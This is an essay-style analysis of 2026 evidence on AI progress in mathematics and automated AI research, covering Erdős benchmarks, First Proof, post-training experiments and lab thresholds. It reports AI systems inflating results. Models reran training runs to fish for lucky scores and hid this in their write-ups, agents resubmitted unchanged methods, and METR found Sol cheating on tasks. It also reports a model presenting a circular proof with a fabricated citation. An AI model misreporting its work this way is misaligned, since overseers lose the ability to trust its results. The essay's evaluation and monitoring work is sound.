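This correction is fair to the other models but may be slightly unfair to Astra. When Astra had actually spent $300, its budget display showed about $140 left, and it paced its work accordingly. With an accurate display, it might have worked faster and either finished Problem 1 in time or done it badly.

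The run disproved a conjecture from 1931, but the rule about budgets excluded that result from the score. A company announcing the same run would have had good reason to lead with it.

### How much two successes can tell us

Two successes in 68 attempts is a rate of 2.9%. If the conjectures were a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 0.4% to 10%. A model that solved none of the 68 could still have a true rate of up to about 5%, so the scores alone are weak evidence of a difference between Astra and the other four models.

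The repeated attempts show a much clearer difference between the models. Epoch AI ran Astra on the same conjectures again, less systematically and often with larger budgets. Counting the original run, Astra resolved Problem 74 in six out of six attempts and Problem 126, the one about prime factors, in four out of four. Each of the ten solutions cost less than $300. The other four models tried each problem once and failed all eight times. Astra was clearly better at these two problems, and the remaining uncertainty is mostly about how it would do on a different list.

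A later model would need a much higher score than Astra before we could be confident that it was better in general. Suppose it solved the same two conjectures as Astra and some others. If the two models were equally good and differed on six problems, one model would solve all six only once in 32 times. With five problems, this would happen once in 16 times, which is too often to meet the usual 5% standard of significance. The later model would therefore have to solve about eight of the 68 problems. A rise from 3% to 6% would mean only two more problems solved, which is too few to meet that standard.

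### The cost of a solution

At $300 per attempt, 66 failures and the two counted successes come to about $20,300, or roughly $10,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom give this figure and suggest it may be modest for an important open problem. The success rate is very uncertain, so the cost per solution is too. It would be about $3,000 at a success rate of 10% and more than $80,000 at 0.4% (using the unrounded end of the interval).

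The true spending was higher because of the pricing mistake. At Astra's real prices, the run must have used about $37,000 worth of tokens. It produced three solutions instead of two, so each cost about $12,000, which is close to the official figure.

Across all its attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures, including two it had missed in the first run. The total cost was over $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture resolved. The extra spending came to about $90,000 to $100,000 for each of the two new results, because almost all of it went on failed attempts. Epoch AI tried 56 of the unsolved conjectures between two and five times, 172 attempts in all, without solving any.

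The conjectures seem to divide into a few that Astra can solve and a large majority that it can't solve on anything like this budget. If every attempt had a 3% chance of success, regardless of the conjecture, the nearly 200 attempts would have produced about six successes, mostly on different problems. Astra succeeded 14 times, but on only five conjectures. Repeating a failed attempt is therefore a poor use of money unless something changes, such as the model, the budget or the advice it gets. The two late successes, Problems 548 and 571, are partial exceptions, since each came in one attempt out of three.

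OpenAI's October release offers only a rough comparison, because the company used a different internal model, chose its own problems and did not require a Lean proof of everything. It counted results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that it claimed a full solution for only 63% of those. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted, which is well inside the interval for Astra. Leech and colleagues estimate the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result, so the budgets may also have been similar. They also mention a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the wide gap between the two OpenAI rates is hard to interpret without knowing how the sets of problems differed.

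### First Proof's first round

Current models search the literature so well that it is hard to tell whether they have solved a problem or found the solution somewhere. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians therefore published *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten questions that had come up in their own research and that they had already answered. They say the answers had never appeared online or in a talk. Each question had a proof of about five pages or less, and most were lemmas, the intermediate steps of larger papers. The team posted encrypted answers, gave everyone a week to attempt the questions and then released the key.

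Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia seemed to solve six of the ten problems, though experts disagreed about one of them, and an OpenAI model solved five. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the two together solved as many as eight at least partially. The best public models had solved two in the team's own tests, and outsiders who worked for a week with more elaborate software added only one.

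The first round fixed the problems in advance but controlled little else. The companies ran their own models, so nobody could verify Google's statement that there had been "absolutely no human intervention". Nobody formally graded the answers either, and there was a lot to grade. Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician, told Howlett that the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with their solutions.

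### The second round

The organisers ran the second round of tests themselves, in May and June 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems from mathematicians who had agreed not to work for AI companies while contributing to the project, and not to discuss the problems with any AI system except in tests where the AI provider kept no data. The proofs could now be up to eight pages long. Before the test, each contributor wrote down what was new in the solution and how hard it had been to find, so that nobody could revise the assessment of difficulty after seeing the results.

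The organisers tested four systems: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt, and three harnesses built by university teams. A harness is a program that calls a model many times and organises its work. Each system had 24 hours to answer all ten problems without human intervention. Thirty experts then refereed the answers as they would for a journal, without knowing which system had written which. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning that the referee wouldn't need to see the correction because any mathematical error was so easy to fix.

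| System | Answers passed | Cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 answers, 17 passed, and they covered seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil gave no answer to one problem because of a technical fault, and the organisers think it plausible that it would otherwise have passed that one too. Faults also corrupted some of Momus's runs, so its score is probably too low.

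The UCLA harness used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its base model and spent about 40 times as much as the plain version, but its answers passed on the same five problems. ProofCouncil, which used mainly the same model, solved two problems that the plain model failed, one of them with a new approach that impressed the referees. A laboratory thinking about automating research may value those results at far more than the extra $3,000. But the table gives little evidence that an expensive harness always gets much more out of a model.

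In February, the public efforts had solved three of the ten problems, and the companies' internal systems had solved eight. By June, systems built on public models could solve seven from a different set. Public models seem to have needed about four months to catch up, though this is only suggestive because the problems differed and ten is a small number. The delay gives some idea of how much earlier a forecaster could see progress by testing the companies' internal models.

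### What the referees faulted

The most common complaint was that the answers covered routine steps in meticulous detail and difficult ones too briefly. The crucial claim would be justified by "standard arguments" or by citing a paper that did not contain it. On Problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had been asked to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, which contains no such theorem. Checking the proof in Lean would have exposed this immediately, but a reader in a hurry might have trusted the citation.

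Some mistakes were much harder to see. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 5 cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only *almost* everywhere, and the whole problem depended on that technical distinction. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

The referees also found copying that they would have called plagiarism in a human paper. Richard Schwartz had written Problem 2 as a variation on a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had recently published. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. Two kept even his labels without citing the paper, and the third cited it only as background for something else. Schwartz had written in advance that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

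A system that admits failure saves readers a lot of work. ProofCouncil said its answer to Problem 4 was incomplete, while ChatGPT presented its circular argument as a proof. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that Aletheia often says it can't solve a problem, and they suspect that many researchers would trade some capability for accuracy. This matters even more in AI research, where believing a wrong answer could mean paying for a useless training run.

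The time mathematicians spent on a problem was a poor guide to how hard it was for AI. Problem 6 came from four or five months of serious work by two mathematicians, and ChatGPT solved it essentially flawlessly for $11. Problem 4 took Larry Guth of MIT about two weeks, working on it a third of the time, but no system made substantial progress on it.

### Solved problems and open problems

A failure on a First Proof problem is more informative than a failure on an open problem, because somebody has already written down a short solution. When Astra fails on the sunflower conjecture, one of the hardest on Bloom's list, we learn only that it hasn't done what no person has done either. Solving an open problem is more impressive, though, and the system can't have found the answer in an unpublished draft or an obscure paper unless Bloom and everybody else overlooked it.

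First Proof also produces scores in the middle of the range, which makes systems easy to compare. In FrontierMath Erdős, four of the five models scored zero, so it can't rank those four, and any of them could improve a great deal before solving a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom raise the opposite concern about First Proof, that its problems may already be too easy, so it makes sense for forecasters to follow both benchmarks.

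Expert grading allows questions that are hard to state in Lean and can reward a good idea in an imperfect proof. But grading 39 answers took 30 experts, and the organisers would have to find experts again for every new system. Fresh problems are also scarce, because a typical mathematician comes up with only a few suitable ones a year.

Other benchmarks of open problems don't need referees or Lean because they ask for an object that a program can test, such as a graph with certain properties. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems can't be put in this form, and that the object may not exist. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems in its earlier benchmark of this kind have no solution of the required form. FrontierMath Erdős mostly avoids this risk by accepting a disproof, although a few conjectures might be neither provable nor disprovable from Lean's axioms.

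### Sweeps through hundreds of problems

Testing on more problems gives more precise success rates, but only if the problems are comparable and the solutions are counted correctly. Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. It is usually said to have dealt with 13 of them, which would be 1.9%.

The 13 include problems whose solutions were already in the literature, so the figure isn't a success rate for solving open problems. Feng and colleagues claim autonomous solutions to only four open questions, or 0.6%. They left out Problem 397, the one from the Chinese selection test. They graded three of the four solutions as having negligible novelty and the fourth as having minor novelty. They write that most of the problems turned out to be "quite elementary" despite having been open for decades.

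The 0.6% figure could understate what Aletheia could prove, because the team checked answers with AI grading as well as human experts, and this process can reject correct proofs. A single success rate is also not very useful for 700 problems that vary so widely in difficulty. It mainly reflects how many easy problems the website contained at the time.

Another sweep shows that successes can be hard to count even when Lean has checked the proofs. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements that Formal Conjectures contained at the time, and resolved nine, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, because the library splits some problems into parts and includes weaker or stronger variants. The agent unambiguously resolved only four of the seven. Two remain open because it settled only some of the parts or a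 variant. The status of the last problem depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The agent disproved the conjecture under one reading and proved it under another, and a third reading is still open.

The 2.5% can't be compared directly with Astra's 2.9% on Bloom's list. Volunteers chose the 353 statements largely by what they felt like formalising, while Bloom chose his 68 for importance and difficulty. A model that solves 3% of Bloom's list is surely much stronger than one that solves 3% of the library.

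### Where the fixed lists fall short

Bloom's list reflects his taste, as he admits. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. A single insight could conceivably settle all seven and raise the score by ten percentage points.

The list also excludes everything that AI had already solved by August 2026. A list of problems left over after earlier attempts by AI makes AI look weaker than a list made before those attempts. Bloom roughly estimated that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of the same calibre, including the unit-distance problem. If he had drawn up the list a year earlier and included them, AI systems would have solved 7% to 10% of it by September, instead of 3%. That range isn't a corrected score, because some of those solutions probably cost far more than $300.

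First Proof has a milder version of the same bias. Before the second round, the authors tried several public models on their problems for up to 30 minutes each, and the organisers dropped two problems that followed quickly from the literature. The models solved none of the remaining ten.

Leakage will get worse with time. Nobody had published a solution to any of the 68 conjectures before August, but Bloom has now written up Astra's five solutions on his website, and future models will be trained on them. Epoch AI plans to remove solved problems when it compares later models. This deals with published solutions that models might memorise, but it leaves a shorter and harder list each time. The conjectures are also public, so a company could spend millions of dollars on them and train its next model on whatever it found. The rules wouldn't prevent this, because they limit spending only during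 the test.

The requirement for a Lean proof probably hides some mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument and then run out of money while formalising it. OpenAI's unit-distance disproof, for example, was later formalised in 1.2 million lines of Lean. At the rate Anthropic paid for its work on AES, $300 buys about three million tokens, or fewer than three per line. Even a model that started with the whole proof would probably have scored zero unless it could find a much shorter formalisation.

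Finally, $300 is a small budget. The famous attacks on HAWK and AES each cost more than 300 times as much. A company that expected an AI to find a better training method probably wouldn't stop it at $300, so the benchmark is better evidence of what AI can do cheaply than of what it can do at all.

### A 3% score and the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis less than three months after Astra scored 3%. The benchmark estimates how often a model succeeds alone, on a small budget, on a problem that somebody else chose for its difficulty. The low score is compatible with the proof, which shows that a model succeeded at least once when an expert chose the approach and steered the work.

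The choice of problem probably explains much of the difference. Bloom listed conjectures whether or not anyone had an idea for proving them. Alpöge took up an approach that a new result from OpenAI had made promising, and he could have dropped the problem if the work had gone badly. Mathematicians normally choose problems the way Alpöge did, and few of them would do well if they had to spend three days on each of 68 famous conjectures.

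The budgets also differed greatly. The Riemann proof has 17 million lines of Lean, while $300 might buy three million tokens, which is less than one token per line. The models differed too, since Epoch AI had not tested the Claude model that Alpöge used in the autumn or any other model from after September. Astra's score would probably have been higher with a better model or a larger budget, but nobody has measured by how much.

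For automated research, the low score is in one respect the more relevant of the two. A laboratory that wants to run thousands of AI researchers can't give each of them the help of someone like Alpöge, so it needs to know how often they succeed without it. Epoch AI concluded in September that AI breakthroughs on such problems were "real but still fairly uncommon", at least when the model had to formalise its work on a $300 budget. But a laboratory's own staff would choose the problems, offer hints and put more money into whatever looked promising. They could get a lot of useful research out of a model that fails 97% of the time on Bloom's list, if they could tell at little expense which attempts had succeeded.

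## Direct tests of AI doing AI research

A laboratory can easily check whether a proof is correct using Lean, but no program can determine whether an idea about training language models is worth pursuing. Several studies in 2026 tested AI agents on real AI research tasks. The agents did well when they had a score to measure their progress, and much worse when they had to judge for themselves what was worth trying or whether they had succeeded.

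### Inventing a training method

In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether AI could invent a method of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a capable assistant. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models. The two models had no internet access and had to beat a strong existing method.

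Epoch AI compared their gains with the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method developed by human researchers. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) had introduced it in January. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a long program learns only whether the program worked, not which part was wrong. But a failed program often produces an error message. SDPO shows the model this feedback and has it act as its own teacher, so it gets a training signal for each part of its attempt. Neither Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper.

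Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Fable 5's did not improve performance. Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times because Sol's method made training much slower. Sol's figure would have been 35% if they had ignored the slowdown. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. When their ideas didn't work, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up at all. If luck gave scores a standard deviation of one point, for example, the best of ten runs would make a useless method look about 1.5 points better than it is, on average.

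Other evaluators have had similar trouble with Sol. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in June that Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. The cheating made Sol's score hard to interpret. A laboratory saves much less labour by using an AI if people have to check every result in case the AI inflated it.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI had finished its report. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of remembering it. Astra's partial copy of SDPO got the highest score of any model. Astra never mentioned SDPO, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. Because of this contamination, we can't tell whether either model could have invented the method. But neither matched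 the original paper's result despite knowing the method, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. These models evidently still struggle to carry out someone else's idea when it needs careful experiments.

The comparison with SDPO is also a little unfair to the models. SDPO worked well enough to publish, and Epoch AI did not compare the models with the methods people tried and dropped. An ordinary researcher with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might also have fallen well short of SDPO. A score of 15% on one problem therefore doesn't mean Sol has 15% of a human researcher's ability. The misleading write-ups are a bigger worry than the low scores, since a laboratory can still learn what not to try from a weak result that is reported honestly.

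Prime Intellect, an AI company, found something similar when it gave agents a scored training task without internet access. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

### Repairing faults that have a score

Agents have done much better on problems where each trial is short and produces a numerical score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to retrain small open models to reduce one fault at a time. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature,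 proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, got a score and tried again.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(result − baseline) / (perfect result − baseline).

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is only 43%, so neglecting one benchmark lowers the score sharply. The agents never saw the test questions, and a method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified, whatever its score.

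The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, their best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents didn't know about, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults, from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents would have cost roughly $130 over that time, not counting GPUs. A researcher paid $150 an hour could cost up to $1,200 for one idea.

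But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150. Even if all 150 were equally good, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations of noise too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, which suggests that even experts can't reliably pick a working method without trying it.

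The agents seem to have won through persistence more than through better ideas. In 30 further runs, agents started from a human idea and did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Agents that explored a wider range of ideas did not score higher either. This fits well with Greenblatt's account of easily checked software projects, since an agent loses half an hour on a bad idea and can see from the score that it should move on.

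Monitoring programs caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of the agents' work. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, much as Sol and Fable 5 did. In this study, a separate program scored the methods and other programs read the code, so the researchers could exclude these cases without relying on the agents' own reports.

### Questions without a score

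Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent the harder task of investigating the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper concerned personas and the other TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent, which ran on Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for GPUs and full internet access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

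The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. But they tested their hypotheses on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, found no effect, and presented this as a discovery. Tests on small datasets can easily miss a real effect, so the conclusions did not follow. The reviewers also criticized the dense writing and unprincipled choices of data and experiments. The highest mark either paper received was 3 out of 4, for the originality of the one on personas, so a lack of new ideas was not the main problem.

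The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. These reviews raised many of the points that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both had given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The rejections alone don't show that AI can recognise bad research, because we don't know whether these AI reviewers would have accepted a good paper.

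When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, nearly all the same failures appeared. Two papers are still a very small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written what they were grading and may have preferred their own approach. Blind review would avoid this bias, and AI-generated papers passed it at a workshop and a major conference in 2025. But when NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that get in, so readers can't tell what share was accepted.

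### Judging research proposals

A laboratory would need less judgement from the agents that do the work if another model could select the promising projects. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The model had to say which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher had preferred. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and the other 18 models did no better than chance.

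Even Fable 5's 60% could be luck. Someone guessing at random on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. If 19 models guessed independently, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that the best of them did as well as Fable 5. But Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could think for longer, and by as much in a second version of the test, which would be surprising if its score were pure luck. The 19 models came out between about October 2025 and the summer of 2026, and apart from Fable 5, even the newer ones did no better than chance. There is therefore little sign that this kind of judgement improved as models got better at mathematics.

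Some of the errors look fixable. Models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Without that question, they scored 17 points higher on the 18 affected pairs.

The benchmark measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. The experts had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and before discussion they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77% by keeping only pairs where a researcher felt confident and saw a large difference. The models therefore failed on the pairs that people found clearest. However, the human ideas in Chen and colleagues' study had poor results, which is a reason not to assume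 that the proposals experts prefer are better.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers from 2026. Six models wrote the proposals after reading the literature up to 2025 in four research areas. The models proposed the tasks and general methods that people took up, but rarely the concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, so these were probably not brilliant ideas that researchers had missed. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had the same difficulty. They started in roughly the right direction but then designed poor experiments.

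### What the laboratories' thresholds measure

The leading AI companies have safety policies with thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the current version took effect on 8 July 2026. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's threshold is met under two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that automation is a plausible cause, rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

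Google DeepMind has separate thresholds for accelerating machine-learning research and for automating it. FutureSearch notes that the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, either of two indicators meets the highest threshold for AI self-improvement. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent, and the lagging indicator is a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

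A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not meet any of these thresholds. Someone might cite it as evidence that a superhuman research scientist is close, but Anthropic's conditions concern the speed and cause of AI progress, and a theorem is not direct evidence of either. For its February 2026 risk report, the company relied on internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited earlier research showing that people answer such questions unreliably.

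By the summer, the question was whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research substantially, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below twofold, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

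On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, Anthropic announced that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based this announcement on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what it had observed from current models. The two statements are compatible, but they show how much such a threshold depends on a company's forecast of its own work.

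### How fast is Anthropic's research going?

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed researchers and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

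METR guesses AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times that rate. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, nevertheless thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because the policy requires only that automation be a plausible cause.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was able to disclose the redactions and how far its conclusions depended on them, and it took no payment except free use of the models for the work. The estimate deserves more trust than an announcement from Anthropic alone, but much less than a formal proof that dozens of outsiders have compiled.

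Cotra uses a simple model to work out how much AI must be helping the researchers. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose that each contributes half. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, doubling total progress means that the contribution from methods must rise from 0.5 to 1.5, or threefold. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Finding better methods, in turn, takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

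√(labour × computing power for experiments),

so with computing power unchanged, a two- to threefold rise needs four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easier discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close, but METR's objections to the February survey are a good reason not to lean on such reports.

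### Fast research with poor judgement

A tenfold gain in labour is hard to reconcile with agents whose papers score 1 out of 6. Part of the explanation is probably that people still do what the agents do badly. The *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute published on 30 November describes AI agents at the companies writing code, fixing infrastructure and running experiments, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents work without people, and the agents failed at those last two tasks.

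According to The Decoder, Anthropic claimed in June that people were making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. This need not contradict the British institute, because a few decisions can matter much more than the rest. Kirgis and colleagues' agents must have made many sensible small choices in six days, but dropping their most ambitious aims on the first day affected the outcome more.

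METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, where progress should be fastest if Hilton's argument is right. The models' research judgement could be improving much more slowly without affecting the index.

### Did the theorems come first?

The table compares what the same models, or closely related ones, achieved in the two areas.

| Model | Mathematics and cryptanalysis | AI research |
|---|---|---|
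| GPT-5.6 Sol | Security proofs for unclonable encryption, in its Ultra version; none of the 68 Erdős conjectures | 15% of SDPO's gain; near chance on TASTE |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jacobian counterexample in July, with Alpöge; none of the 68 | No gain on Epoch AI's test; 60% on TASTE |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ten results in August, by an internal version; two of the 68 | Best score on Epoch AI's test, but it knew the method |
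| Unreleased Claude models | Two-thirds of the zeta zeros in August; the lattice attack in November | Part of the evidence that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed |

Fable 5 helped settle a conjecture that had been open for decades, with Alpöge steering it. Without human help, it failed to invent a useful training method with 3,000 GPU-hours and failed on all 68 Erdős conjectures. Human help explains part of this difference, so a model that helps produce an impressive theorem may still have very little ability to do AI research alone.

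The order is different if we ask when AI began to speed up research that people still direct. METR dates the faster progress at Anthropic from about October 2025. The unit-distance disproof, the first prominent result in mathematics, came in May 2026, and the attacks on HAWK and AES came in July. A famous theorem would therefore have come at least half a year too late to warn of the acceleration. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up, so AI's own effect may have begun later, though most likely still before the more famous theorems of the autumn.

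AI research has not been fully automated, so the theorems came first. No one knows how long before full automation they came, and the tests of judgement don't yet show a gain as large as the one in mathematics.

These results may look different inside the companies, because Sol and Fable 5 had been out for about four months when Epoch AI published, and both companies had stronger models by then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, and that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Nobody has published a result for those models on Epoch AI's task or on a question like the ones Kirgis and colleagues set. Either test would need a new paper that the model has not seen and a company willing to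 let outsiders choose the paper.

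## How these indicators compare with forecasts from benchmarks

Direct tests of AI research are too few to show a trend, so people who forecast when AI will automate it mostly extrapolate from benchmarks. They plot many models' scores on the same tasks against release dates, fit a line or curve, and extend it to a threshold that they think corresponds to automated research. That threshold is usually a judgement rather than a measurement, and the choice of threshold can change the forecast date as much as anything in the data.

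### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a human expert. For the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, it paid people to attempt the tasks, with bonuses for speed or success, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gave the same tasks to twelve models released between 2019 and 2025, and fitted a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* hours is

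1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ),

where β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter. If β were 1, for example, it would be a quarter of *h*.

The time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling about every seven months. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* calculates that growth has since sped up to about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets and can no longer be scaled up so quickly.

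METR is running out of tasks that are long enough. Most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the current set take 16 hours or more. A horizon near that length can therefore change a lot if a model solves one more or one fewer of them. Longer tasks are expensive to make, since timing each one means paying several experts to work on it for weeks.

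Cheating makes the measurements even less certain. METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three robust.

### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling every *D* months, the time until it reaches a threshold is

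*D* × log₂(threshold / current horizon).

If automated research needs a horizon of one working month (167 hours), then the lowest of Sol's three figures, 11.3 hours in late June 2026, is 3.9 doublings short. The table shows when the horizon would reach one working month and one working year, at the recent and the original doubling times.

| Threshold | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
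|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | September 2028 | November 2030 |

The slower doubling time delays the first date by about 14 months and the second by more than two years. How cheating is counted affects the dates just as much. Starting from 71 hours, the fast trend would have reached a working month in November 2026, but on the most generous count Sol had already passed that mark in June. Yet on Epoch AI's test of AI research, Sol achieved only 15% of the gain from a recent human training method. Either the generous count is misleading or a one-month horizon on software tasks is far too low a threshold for automated research, and probably both are true.

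### Epoch's capabilities index

An index that combines many benchmarks is less likely to become too easy, because the harder benchmarks can still measure progress after models master the easy ones. Epoch AI introduced such an index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in October 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025*, it uses over three dozen benchmarks and needs at least four scores for each model.

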